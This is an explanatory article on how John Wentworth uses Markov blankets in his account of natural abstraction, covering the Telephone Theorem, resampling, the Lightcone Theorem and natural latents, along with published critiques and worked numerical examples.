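# Markov blankets in John Wentworth's account of natural abstraction

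## Markov blankets and abstraction as information relevant far away

In probability theory, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), used Markov blankets in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2020 and 2021 to try to describe abstraction mathematically. People use abstraction when they treat a star as a single point with a mass, or describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the molecules. In Wentworth's account, an abstraction of some part of the world is the information about it that matters to parts far away. Markov blankets give "far away" a meaning even where there is no obvious distance to measure.

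### Blankets and cuts in a causal model

A causal model, or Bayes net, is a directed graph of random variables in which each variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Here are six variables for one day in a small town:

```
season → rain → river → flood → late bus
                          ↑
                    blocked drain
```

The graph amounts to a claim about the joint distribution, namely that it breaks up into one factor per variable:

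P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(river | rain) · P(drain) · P(flood | river, drain) · P(late bus | flood)

Say that it rains on half of all days, and that the river is either high or low and matches the rain nine days in ten. Mutual information measures how strongly two such variables depend on each other. It is the average number of bits that knowing one gives about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

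The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when they are independent. In this example, rain and river share about 0.53 bits, and would share a full bit if they always matched. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if someone who already knows the third learns nothing about one from the other. Season and river are conditionally independent given the rain.

*On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* restates the original definition of a Markov blanket before applying it to living cells. Under this definition, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. For the river, these are the rain, the flood and the drain. The drain is included, although no arrow joins it to the river, because it carries information about the river for anyone who knows about the flood. Suppose that the drain is blocked one day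 in five, and that the road floods whenever the river is high or the drain is blocked. Learning of a flood raises the chance of a high river from 50% to 83%. Then learning that the drain is blocked brings the chance back to 50%, because the blocked drain already accounts for the flood, while learning that the drain is clear raises the chance to 100%. Knowing about the rain as well changes these figures but not the pattern. Someone who knows about the rain, the flood and the drain learns nothing more about the river from the season or the bus.

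Wentworth uses the term more loosely. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), where he asks what information survives a long series of blankets, a blanket is any cut that divides the graph in two, and the values carried by the arrows across the cut screen off each side from the other. For example, a cut through the arrow from river to flood leaves season, rain and river on one side, and drain, flood and bus on the other. Only the state of the river crosses the cut, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about the flood or the bus from the season or the rain. This works for any cut, because a path between the two sides must follow an arrow that crosses the cut, and the variable at the tail of that arrow is already known. The textbook blanket is a special case. If the cut is a loop around the river and the flood, the arrows that cross it start at the rain, the drain and the flood, which make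 up the river's textbook blanket.

In a causal model of physics, each variable describes one place at one moment, so a Markov blanket can separate variables in time as well as space. Wentworth's example is a box that someone closes and later opens. If a person shuts a cup of hot tea in the box at noon and takes it out at one, the morning affects the inside through the state of the box at closing, and the inside affects the afternoon through its state at opening. The blanket therefore includes the state of the inside at noon and at one, as well as the state of the walls for the whole hour.

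In AXRP's episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth pictured blankets as small, nested four-dimensional spheres of spacetime, but added that any surface would do and that a blanket need not be a surface in spacetime at all. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the blankets can be packed closely or loosely, so counting them gives no unit of distance. Wentworth agreed. The blankets define what it means to get farther and farther away, but not how far one thing is from another.

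### The 2020 definition

Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) starts with a collection of variables and gives each variable X a set of nearby variables. How to choose them depends on the application. They may be the ones close to X in space or time, or a Markov blanket may fix them. Everything outside X and its neighbours counts as far away. A summary f(X) then has to satisfy

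P[far variables | f(X)] = P[far variables | X]

The summary f(X) is exactly as useful as X itself for predicting the far variables, and has the same mutual information with them. Statisticians call such a function a sufficient statistic. When a person types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor's arithmetic circuit matter a few microns away, but what appears on the monitor depends only on the numbers the voltages represent.

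X always passes this test as a summary of itself, so much smaller summaries that also pass are the ones of interest. The smallest is the forecast P[far variables | X], as a function of X, because a summary doesn't need to distinguish two values of X that lead to the same forecast. It may not be the easiest summary to compute with. Its size depends on which variables count as far away. Suppose the town measures its river in centimetres, and the road floods when the water tops the bank. If the late bus is the only far variable, one bit recording whether the water is over the bank is enough. If the season is also a far variable, the summary may have to keep more, since a very high river can be better evidence of winter than one just over the bank.

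*Public Static: What is Abstraction?* (2020), Wentworth's more polished statement of the idea, explains why he defines abstraction in terms of distance. An abstraction throws information away and still answers some questions correctly, but if the questions can be chosen afterwards, any map is a perfect abstraction of any territory. Requiring the questions to be about things far away fixes them in advance. Distance also suggests why small summaries should exist, since noisy variables lie between X and whatever is far away, and the noise wipes out most of the detail.

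The nearby variables appear on neither side of the equation, because the definition averages over them. If they form a blanket between X and the far variables, the average is

P[far | X] = Σ P[far | nearby] · P[nearby | X]

with the sum running over the possible values of the nearby variables. Holding them fixed would defeat the purpose. A blanket with known values screens X off completely, and the best summary of X would then be nothing at all. Wentworth argues from cases: a person wondering what one voltage means for the monitor is happy to average over the likely voltages of the wires next to it.

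Averaging involves a choice, though, because what matters about X can depend on its neighbours. For example, a program might return one of two stored values according to a third. One could keep everything about X that would matter in some case, but Wentworth keeps only what matters on average, which can discard a lot. Suppose X is a coin flip, and the far variable records whether X matches a second fair coin nearby. Averaged over the second coin, X gives no information about the far variable, so X is discarded under his definition. Yet anyone who can see the second coin can work out the far variable from X.

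### Prediction and planning

Prediction is only one use for a summary. A high river is evidence of rain, but pumping water into the river to make it high is not. Somebody making plans needs to know what follows from *setting* X, written do(X = x), and this calls for a second version of the definition:

P[far | do(f(X) = f\*), do(S = s\*)] = P[far | do(X = x\*), do(S = s\*)]

Here x\* is any value of X whose summary is f\*, and S is any set of far variables that the planner may also want to set. The expression do(f(X) = f\*) means setting X to any value with that summary. The equation requires that the choice of value make no difference, whatever the planner does to the far variables.

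That is a strong condition for physical systems to meet. *Public Static* points out that the usual description of a fluid fails if someone pushes all the molecules in a small cell into one corner. It proposes a weaker condition, under which an intervention draws the detailed state at random from the states consistent with the summary.

Wentworth's example of a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles illustrates both versions. X is the route through the Bay Area, the nearby variables are the other details of leaving the area, and the far variables are whatever happens in Los Angeles. The proposed summary is the choice of highway for the long middle leg and a rough time.

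A friend in Los Angeles is predicting which streets the car will use and when. If the summary is good, a friend who knows which highway the car takes and when it gets there gains nothing from a list of San Francisco streets. The friend doesn't know which traffic lights were red, and averages over them. The driver's problem is different because the driver chooses the route, and may also be comparing several routes through Los Angeles, which play the part of S. For each of these Los Angeles routes, every way through the Bay Area that reaches the same highway at the same time must lead to the same results. If this holds, the driver can decide to reach the highway by noon and work out the details later.

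The two versions can require different summaries. Suppose that drivers who take the scenic way out of San Francisco tend to take scenic roads in Los Angeles too. The friend can then learn something from the detour about Los Angeles that the highway and the hour leave out, so the summary must include it. *Making* a driver take the detour would not change the driver's taste in roads, so the smaller summary is still enough for planning. Wentworth's final criterion requires the summary to support both predictions from X and interventions on X, under any interventions on the far variables.

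### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The definition doesn't guarantee that small summaries exist, or that anybody thinks in terms of them. Those are claims about the world, and Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides them into three. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can hold the information relevant far away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only its angle of rotation. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds will learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two as empirical and the third as more mathematical, a matter of proving theorems, with experiments to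 show which theorems to look for. The claims can fail separately, since a world might have small summaries everywhere while its inhabitants think in other concepts.

Wentworth argues that AI alignment requires translating between human concepts and an AI system's own, because people care about things like trees, cars and other people rather than quantum states. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, systems of many designs will learn roughly the concepts that people have, and researchers can hope to specify those concepts precisely and find them inside a neural network.

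### Blankets around organisms and agents

Many readers will know Markov blankets from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who uses them for a different purpose. His free energy principle treats any physical thing that persists as if it were inferring the properties of its surroundings. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) calls the blanket the principle's core construct, which separates a "thing" from its environment. According to *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, a bacterium's blanket consists of the cell membrane and the actin filaments, and given their states the inside of the cell is independent of the outside. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) uses "nested blankets" for blankets made up of smaller blankets, whereas Wentworth uses the phrase for a sequence of non-overlapping blankets, each of which separates all the earlier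 ones from the rest of the graph.

Andrew Critch, another writer on AI alignment, also looks for the edge of a living system. His *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the world into an organism's interior (its "viscera"), its environment and a boundary between them. The viscera mainly control the active part of the boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive part. Real boundaries leak information, so Critch uses mutual information to measure the leakage in each direction, and calls a boundary perfect when both amounts are zero. He mentions Wentworth's interest in blankets, and adds that decision theory also needs to separate action from perception.

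For Friston and Critch, there is a right place to draw the blanket, whereas Wentworth lets the analyst choose any nested sequence of cuts, including ones that pass through an animal, and then ask what information crosses them. He also told the AXRP podcast that physics contains no fundamental barrier between an agent and its environment, and that the line people draw between them is essentially the boundary of an abstraction.

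*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents an argument, credited to Sam Eisenstat, that bears on Wentworth's account. In a causal graph of low-level physics, a Markov blanket is a set of nodes that stays the same whatever values the variables take. Such a set can enclose an agent that sits still or moves on a predictable course. But if a mouse runs left or right depending on what it hears, the nodes that contain it depend on the sound, so no fixed set of nodes encloses all of the mouse and nothing else. Waiting to see which way it runs does not help, because the blanket is a property of the model before the variables are given values. One could build a graph with a node for "the mouse at this moment", wherever it is, but whoever builds that graph has already found the mouse and does not need a blanket to locate it.

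Wentworth replied in a comment that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He called a cut through the nodes of a graph a "structural" Markov blanket. More generally, any random variable counts as a blanket if one chunk of the world is independent of another given its value, and such a variable can be a complicated function of the physics. The temperature of the mouse's skin is one such variable, and it stays well defined wherever the mouse goes. Demski marked the post "no longer endorsed" and pointed readers to the comment.

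The withdrawal was partial. Wentworth thought that a version of the argument carried over to the general notion, and that the simplest setup lacked something to do with where the agent is. Demski disagreed, but saw a different problem: variables not tied to the causal graph may lack the causal properties that let one speak of an agent's inputs and outputs, and Critch, the post's main target, needs those properties. The title now includes the narrower qualification "Unless they're non-causal; see comments."

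So the argument still holds against structural blankets, including the cuts in *The Telephone Theorem*. It matters little there, because Wentworth does not require a cut to follow the outline of any object. But it becomes a problem when someone wants the abstraction of a particular mouse, because a cut drawn around the mouse's location at noon may no longer contain the mouse a minute later.

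## Nested blankets and the Telephone Theorem

A single Markov blanket separates two parts of the world, but information may cross it without loss. Wentworth's main result, the Telephone Theorem, is about a long sequence of blankets, each enclosing the one before. He named it after the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. One player may lose only a little information, such as whether a word was "dish" or "fish". By the end of a long line, these losses have usually turned the message into nonsense, although its length may have come through fairly well.

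### Blankets as messages

In *The Telephone Theorem*, somebody tries to measure the temperature of a toaster from the air some distance away. Call the toaster's temperature M0. Around the toaster one can draw a thin layer of air M1, then a second layer M2 that encloses the first, and so on out to the thermometer. The toaster can affect M2 only through M1, so M1 screens off M2 from the toaster. In general,

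P(Mn+1 | Mn, Mn−1, …, M0) = P(Mn+1 | Mn)

A sequence with this property is a Markov chain, written M0 → M1 → M2 → … The state of a layer has to cover the whole period of the experiment, as with the walls of the closed box, because a single snapshot could miss a warm draught that passed through earlier.

A layer can pass information on without copying it. The air gets cooler with distance from the toaster, but a predictable drop in temperature loses no information, because anyone who knows about it can correct for it. Information is lost through unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents.

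The blankets can also follow one another in time. For a sealed box of gas, let Mn be a snapshot of the position and velocity of every molecule after n seconds. Each snapshot screens off earlier snapshots from later ones, so the snapshots also form a Markov chain, in which "far away" means much later.

### Why the losses die out

The first half of the proof shows that information about M0 can't keep draining away at a steady rate. Two neighbouring layers together reveal a certain amount about M0, and one can add it up in either order:

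I(M0; Mn) + I(M0; Mn+1 | Mn) = I(M0; Mn+1) + I(M0; Mn | Mn+1)

Here I(X; Y | Z) is the average information that X gives about Y for someone who already knows Z. The second term on the left is zero, because Mn screens off Mn+1 from M0. That leaves

I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mn+1) = I(M0; Mn | Mn+1) ≥ 0

So the loss at each step equals the information about M0 that the inner layer would still add once the outer layer is known. This can't be negative, so information about M0 never increases from one layer to the next. This is the data processing inequality.

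Mutual information can't fall below zero either. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, provided it starts out finite. The later losses can't add up to more than the information M1 holds about M0. If that is one bit, at most ten later steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more, and at most a thousand can lose a thousandth or more. Sufficiently late steps therefore lose almost nothing, though the limit may be zero.

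For example, let M0 consist of two independent fair bits, A and B. Each layer copies A exactly, and copies B with a probability of 0.1 of flipping it. After n layers, B has its original value with probability ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ), which gives these amounts of information about the original bits:

| Layer | Bits about A | Bits about B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 |

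The first step loses 0.47 bits, and the step from layer 10 to layer 11 loses about 0.003. The noise is just as strong by then, and each step still removes about a third of the remaining information about B, but very little remains. The total information left approaches one bit, all of it about A.

### What a lossless step requires

The second half of the proof asks what has to be true of a step that loses nothing at all. In that case Mn adds nothing for someone who knows Mn+1, and the chain already guarantees that Mn+1 adds nothing for someone who knows Mn. Both layers must therefore lead to the same forecast of M0. For any values m and m′ that can occur together,

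P(M0 | Mn = m) = P(M0 | Mn = m, Mn+1 = m′) = P(M0 | Mn+1 = m′)

Statisticians call such a forecast, made after seeing the evidence, a posterior distribution. If f(Mn) is the posterior over M0 given Mn, and g(Mn+1) is the posterior given Mn+1, then

f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) with probability 1

A deterministic constraint is a quantity that an observer can compute from either of two neighbouring blankets with the same result. In a game of telephone where every player gets the message's length right, that length is a deterministic constraint.

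The constraint must also preserve all the information the layer contains about M0, so that P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | f(Mn)). Otherwise any constant function would qualify. The posterior meets this condition, as does any invertible relabelling of it. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works through the argument for variables with finitely many values and also proves the converse, so two neighbouring layers hold the same amount of information about M0 exactly when functions f and g with both properties exist.

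Together, the two halves give the Telephone Theorem. In the limit of many nested blankets, deterministic constraints carry all the surviving information about M0. For the two bits, the constraint is the value of A.

### What survives in a gas

In the sealed box, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are the same in every snapshot. Wentworth concludes that these are the quantities needed to make long-range predictions about the gas. Physicists already describe a gas by these quantities, or equivalently by its temperature, density and pressure.

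Other information about the molecules doesn't last, because their motion is chaotic. Wentworth told AXRP that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. At that rate, thirty collisions turn an error of a billionth of a degree into about one degree, and after ten more the ball could be going anywhere. A later post, *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, puts this in terms of digits. A longer forecast depends on more decimal places of the starting positions, and nobody has measured those extra digits. Collisions don't amplify an error in the energy, so someone who knows the energy to within 1% today will still know it to within 1% next year if the box stays sealed.

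The same post uses a random function to show how a little missing information can ruin a forecast. Suppose a function has a million input bits and one output bit, and somebody chose the output for each possible input by flipping a coin. A person who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still has 2⁵⁰ possible inputs to consider. Almost exactly half of them give a 1, so this person can hardly do better than guess. A conserved quantity is a rare kind of function that doesn't behave like this.

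In exact classical mechanics, however, two different starting states never lead to the same later state. A complete snapshot of the gas at any time would therefore determine the first snapshot, and no information about M0 would ever be lost. Filan raised this problem on AXRP, and Wentworth answered that the loss occurs in the step from the system to the observer, whose measurements can't tell nearby states apart. That explains why people are uncertain, but limited measurements don't generally form a Markov chain, since an old reading can add to what the latest one reveals. *The Telephone Theorem* avoids this problem by relying on quantum uncertainty, which the chaos quickly amplifies. If each step adds a little randomness, complete snapshots still form a Markov chain, but information about the early ones can disappear.

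### Information that survives without an exact constraint

Information can also last without exact constraints. Wentworth describes a person who cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and then repeats this with each new piece, so that layer n contains 2ⁿ strings. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance s². Each layer is a blanket between the earlier strings and the later ones, but no length in one layer exactly equals a length in the next.

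If each string were copied only once, the errors would pile up. After n copies the variance would be n·s², and information about the original length would fall towards zero. With two copies of every string, the errors partly cancel in the average. The average of layer n differs from the average of the layer before by the mean of 2ⁿ independent errors, which has variance s²/2ⁿ. The average of layer n therefore measures the original string with an error variance of

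s²(½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ) = s²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

This stays below s² however many layers there are. The average of a very late layer is about as good a guide to the original as one direct copy. Suppose original lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and cutting errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm. Layer 1 then holds about 3.8 bits of information about the original, and the amount falls towards 3.3 bits in later layers. In a single line of copies, only half a bit is left after a hundred steps.

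The average carries the surviving information, but it becomes a deterministic constraint only in the limit. The averages of layers 10 and 11 typically differ by about s/45, and those of layers 20 and 21 by about s/1,400. Wentworth suspected that every constraint of this kind involves averaging over independent errors, but he had no proof.

Mathematicians have studied a version with bits in place of strings, called broadcasting on trees, in which each copy flips with probability δ. According to *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2018), the original bit remains partly recoverable at any depth if (1 − 2δ)² times the tree's branching number is greater than 1. The branching number is 2 when everyone makes two copies. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) notes that this threshold is sharp for bits on regular trees.

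In a single line, information about bit B, with its flip probability of 0.1, eventually shrinks toward zero by a factor of 0.64 per step. If each copy gives rise to two more, the product is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, which is greater than 1, so some information about B survives forever. If the flip probability is above about 0.146, two copies are too few and the information is lost. The strings have no such threshold, since some information about the original length survives for any value of s.

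In a tree, the number of copies per layer has to grow exponentially with depth. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* shows that much smaller layers can be enough if each variable has several parents and can combine what it receives from them. When the noise is low enough, some networks of this kind preserve the original bit even though their layers grow only as the logarithm of the depth.

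Wentworth writes that an approximate constraint works as long as the approximation improves at each step and converges to perfect determinism. That is slightly too generous, because the errors also have to shrink fast enough. Suppose that a single line of copies flips B with probability 1/4 at the first step, then 1/6, 1/8, 1/10 and so on. The copying gets better at every step and becomes perfect in the limit. But each step multiplies the correlation with the original by one minus twice the flip probability, so after n steps it is

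½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

and all the information is eventually lost. If the flip probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, about 0.06 bits survive forever.

### How much the theorem establishes

Lang commented on Wentworth's post with what he called an "uncharitable summary", which makes the mathematics look "pretty tautological". On this reading, the theorem makes two claims. The first is that an observer who wants to predict M0 from Mn can discard everything except the posterior P(M0 | Mn), which is true by definition because the posterior is the prediction. The second is that these posteriors eventually stop changing much, because an observer can't keep losing information forever. Lang still found the result interesting and said that the proof had not been trivial to him.

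He thought that Wentworth wanted to make a stronger claim, that familiar quantities such as a gas's pressure or a message's length can replace the posterior. The proof gives no general way to find such quantities. Physicists knew about energy long before anyone analyzed a gas using nested blankets. For an unfamiliar system, the theorem guarantees that some function carries the surviving information, but the function it supplies is the posterior itself.

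Lang also pointed out that the theorem fixes what is to be predicted. The 2020 definition of abstraction summarised a nearby thing to predict everything far from it, whereas in the theorem f summarises a distant layer to predict M0. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one can discard information about a nearby object when there are many distant things to predict. Within a single chain the difference is small, because anything about M0 that matters at one layer must also have mattered at the layer before. But to use Filan's example, a house might have two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Blankets that extend in one direction can preserve only the cartoon, while a summary for predicting everything far away needs both signals.

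Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, uses the Telephone Theorem as an example of a result that readers can overinterpret. Writing the constraint as f without saying that f is the posterior can lead readers to imagine a small, interpretable summary, but the theorem places no limit on its size. If every layer copies the previous one perfectly, the chain satisfies the theorem, and the "summary" at any distance is the whole of M0. The same is true of a gas that obeys exact classical mechanics, because its complete snapshots never lose information. The summary is small only if most of the information is lost along the way, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

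Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the equation f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) can have probability zero at every layer, so "deterministic" does not mean that its probability approaches 1 as n grows. For example, neighbouring averages of the strings are never exactly equal, however close they get. The two bits are another example if one uses the full posterior. The observer gives B's current value a 55.4% chance of being the original at layer 10 and a 54.3% chance at layer 11. These forecasts approach 50%, but they are never exactly equal at neighbouring layers.

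The two posteriors do get closer together. Wentworth's proof dealt only with steps that lose no information, not with chains in which the information keeps shrinking slightly. Chan handled those chains by proving that the posteriors converge in probability, meaning that for any chosen margin, the chance that the posteriors from two late layers differ by more than that margin goes to zero. Wentworth had discussed this qualification in a section of his original post, but his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* left out the limit and described the constraints as "exactly equal between two parts of the system". People use abstractions at finite distances, where a partly lost bit like B can still be useful.

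### Searching for constraints

Wentworth valued the theorem mainly as a computational shortcut. He wanted to calculate abstractions in simulated worlds, and doing so directly requires working out the distribution of some variables given others far away. That means adding up the effects of all the noise in between, which is a #P-complete problem and so at least as hard as NP-complete problems. The answer can also be too large to write down. If a piece of a chair consists of a hundred small patches of wood, and each patch can be in ten states, a complete table of their joint distribution has 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

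A constraint requires much less. It consists of two functions, f and g, and one can look for them by solving an equation between neighbouring chunks of the system. This may still be difficult, but it avoids summing over everything in between. Wentworth also had a precedent in statistical mechanics, where physicists predict the state a gas will settle into from its conserved quantities alone. They use the method for distance in time, and the theorem extends it to any direction in which one can nest blankets.

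Wentworth had found the link between lossless steps and constraints two and a half months before the theorem, but had given up on it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic systems. Then, while staring at a diagram of nested blankets, he realised that mutual information has to level off as one moves outwards, even with noise at every step.

The shortcut works only if the search does not need the posterior, because P(M0 | Mn) is the kind of long-range distribution that takes too much computation to find. A search for exact constraints between neighbours meets this condition, and would find energy in a gas or bit A in the two-bit chain. Approximate constraints are harder to judge from a single pair of layers. A bit that flips once in a thousand steps looks almost perfectly conserved between neighbouring layers, yet after a thousand layers only about 0.01 bits of information about its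 original value remain. The average length of the strings looks less reliable in the early layers but lasts forever. Telling the two apart requires tracking how the error changes over many layers.

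## Removing the dependence on chosen blankets and infinite distance

As an account of abstraction, the Telephone Theorem has two defects. Each sequence of nested blankets has its own summary, so the house with two antennas has one abstraction toward the cartoon and another toward the heart rates. The theorem also covers only the limit of infinitely many layers, and Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that most useful abstractions don't persist that far. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out the information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy.

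### Resampling

Wentworth tackled the choice of blankets in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). Whatever survives a long sequence of blankets must be present in every layer, so a person could throw away part of the system and recover the information from the rest. Wentworth calls such information redundant, and he proposed a procedure for finding it:

1. Draw a value for every variable from their joint distribution.
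2. Pick one variable, discard its value, and draw a new one given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, picking a variable at random each time, and ask what the final values still reveal about the original ones.

Statisticians call this Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting values as soon as possible, whereas Wentworth is interested in whatever information about those values persists.

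In his simplest example, one variable is a coin flip and the other is a written record of it. If the record is always right, resampling never changes either value, because each determines the other. If the record is wrong one time in ten, resampling the two in turn works like the noisy copying of bit B in the previous section, and after ten resamplings only about 0.01 bits of information about the original values remain.

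For the gear, each variable describes the positions and velocities of about a hundred atoms in a tiny patch of metal. The average motion of the atoms in any patch gives a good estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. If someone resamples one patch, the other patches still determine the speed, so the new values have to match it. The other patches don't determine the random motion of the individual atoms, so resampling replaces it with fresh noise.

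Real redundancy is rarely perfect, and Wentworth's example of a stick shows what happens then. Suppose that *n* people measure the stick, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. Resampling the length, given the measurements, puts it about σ/√n away from their average. Resampling all the measurements, given the new length, puts their average about σ/√n away from that. The length and the average therefore wander off together, and after *t* rounds they have typically drifted by

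σ · √(2t/n)

With 10,000 measurements and an error of 1 cm, the drift is about 0.14 cm after 100 rounds, 1.4 cm after 10,000 rounds and 14 cm after a million. Information about the original length lasts for roughly *n* rounds, after which the drift exceeds the error of a single measurement.

So whether resampling conserves the length depends on the order of two limits. The length never drifts if the number of measurements goes to infinity first, but the original length is lost if that number stays fixed and the procedure runs forever. Resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values of any finite set of variables in which every combination of values is possible. Wentworth therefore worked with infinitely many variables and said he would mostly ignore the subtleties about limits, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

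### One summary for every sequence of blankets

Let F stand for everything that resampling conserves. Wentworth's main claim is that, for *any* infinite sequence of nested blankets B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on,

I(B₁; Bₖ | F) → 0 as k → ∞

Someone who knows F learns almost nothing more about the first blanket from a very distant one, whichever sequence of blankets they choose. In the gear example, the rattling of one patch is independent of the rattling far away, given the rotation. In the example of the house with two antennas, F contains both the cartoon and the heart rates.

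According to the Telephone Theorem, only deterministic constraints carry information over long distances. Nested blankets don't overlap, so resampling one variable changes at most one of two neighbouring blankets. The other still fixes the constraint's value, so the new draw must agree with that value. Every constraint that carries information far away is therefore part of F.

This is only a sketch. Wentworth described his standard as "physics-level rigor" and expected subtle errors in the proofs. It also relies on a separate locality claim, that the resampled variables, given the starting values, still interact only with their neighbours in the original graph. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported in 2023 that Wentworth now considered his proof of that claim incorrect. They sketched a more direct argument that F contains the summary from every sequence of blankets, but did not formalise it either.

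The argument also doesn't show that F is small. A commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* pointed out that Wentworth assumes F and then shows what it must contain, without constructing a small F for any realistic system. With infinitely many variables, F might hold an infinite amount of information.

### The objection from finite systems

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, questioned Wentworth about these results for many hours and published a critical review in 2023. He had tried to break a version of the theorem with a sequence that repeated the same variable forever. Wentworth answered that the variables must all be different, and confirmed that the theorem therefore needs infinitely many of them. Soares then found an infinite system whose mutual information was not the limit of the mutual information in its finite approximations.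 He wanted a theory that would explain concepts such as "window" even though the world has only finitely many windows.

Physicists often use equations that work well in finite cases and ignore mathematicians' worries about infinity. Soares complained that Wentworth had done the reverse.

The theorem fails for a finite number of measurements of the stick. Resampling eventually conserves nothing, so F is empty, and the theorem would then imply that the measurements are independent. But they are strongly related, because they are all measurements of the same stick.

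Soares thought someone could probably repair the theorem. Wentworth conceded that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations", and told Chan, Lang and Jenner that finite cases had become a major focus of his work.

### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem, published in May 2023 with contributions from David Lorell, holds exactly in finite systems. Distance in the theorem is the number of steps from neighbour to neighbour in the graph. In a causal model, a variable's neighbours are the members of its textbook Markov blanket.

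The sampler starts from a state X⁰, drawn from the system's distribution, and runs for T steps. At each step it resamples a set of variables, no two of which are neighbours, given their neighbours' values. The final state X has the same distribution as X⁰, so one can treat X as the system and X⁰ as a hidden variable. By the theorem, any sets of variables in X that are at least 2T apart are exactly independent given X⁰.

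The proof relies mainly on a Markov blanket. All the variables at distance T from a region R form a blanket between everything nearer to R and everything farther away. The proof then uses a second sampler that never resamples the blanket. Given X⁰, the blanket's values are known and never change, so the inside and the outside evolve independently.

Freezing the blanket affects other variables, but the effect spreads by only one neighbour per step. R is T away from the blanket, and anything at least 2T from R is at least T away on the other side. In T steps, the effect doesn't get to either of them. R and the distant variables therefore have the same joint distribution in both samplers, and must be independent in the ordinary sampler too. (The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains everything that a signal from an event can reach.)

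Here the blanket is at a fixed distance, and the proof doesn't require an infinite sequence. For example, in a row of a thousand patches of metal, 50 steps of resampling make any patches at least 100 apart independent given the starting state.

However, X⁰ is as large as the system itself. With T = 0, the theorem is trivial because knowing X⁰ already means knowing all of X. A larger T lets the sampler discard more of X⁰, but guarantees independence only over longer distances. Wentworth proposed keeping just the part of X⁰ that still affects the forecast of X. He left open how to approximate this summary and how to represent it efficiently.

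One commenter doubted that the theorem had much to do with abstraction, because abstraction discards a lot of information that *could* have mattered but turns out to be noise. The theorem seemed to allow discarding only information from too far away to have ever mattered. Wentworth replied that the sampler discards the noise on the way from X⁰ to X, and that the theorem shows one can build from the remainder a summary that still makes distant variables independent. He compared this to recovering the unknown bias of a die from many rolls, which are independent once the bias is known. The commenter accepted the comparison but still saw the theorem as a nice example to try techniques on, rather than a foundation. That seems fair, since the theorem would also hold in a system where nothing gets lost and the summary is enormous.

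### Natural latents

Meanwhile, Wentworth had begun to define abstractions without a sampler. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain how the observed variables are related. In December 2022 he proposed looking for the *minimal* latent, which makes the observed variables independent and can be computed from any other latent that does so. All the observed variables except one, taken together as a latent, already make the whole set independent, since only one unknown is left. A minimal latent must therefore be computable from the observed variables with any one of them left out, which is also the condition for surviving resampling.

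Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this into a theory with explicit error bounds. They call a latent Λ natural over observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the observed variables are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: each observed variable is enough, on its own, to determine Λ.

This redundancy is stronger than the kind resampling requires, where the *rest* of the system has to determine the information. The two kinds coincide when there are only two variables. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions, because any moderately large chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and well-separated chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

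The central theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and some other latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. With two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, redundancy means that Λ′ can be worked out from either one alone, and mediation means that the two are independent given Λ. Independent variables can both determine the same quantity only if it has one possible value, so Λ′ can have only one value once Λ is known.

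The theorem also holds approximately. If ε_med is the mediation error and ε_red the redundancy error, both in bits, then with two observed variables

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

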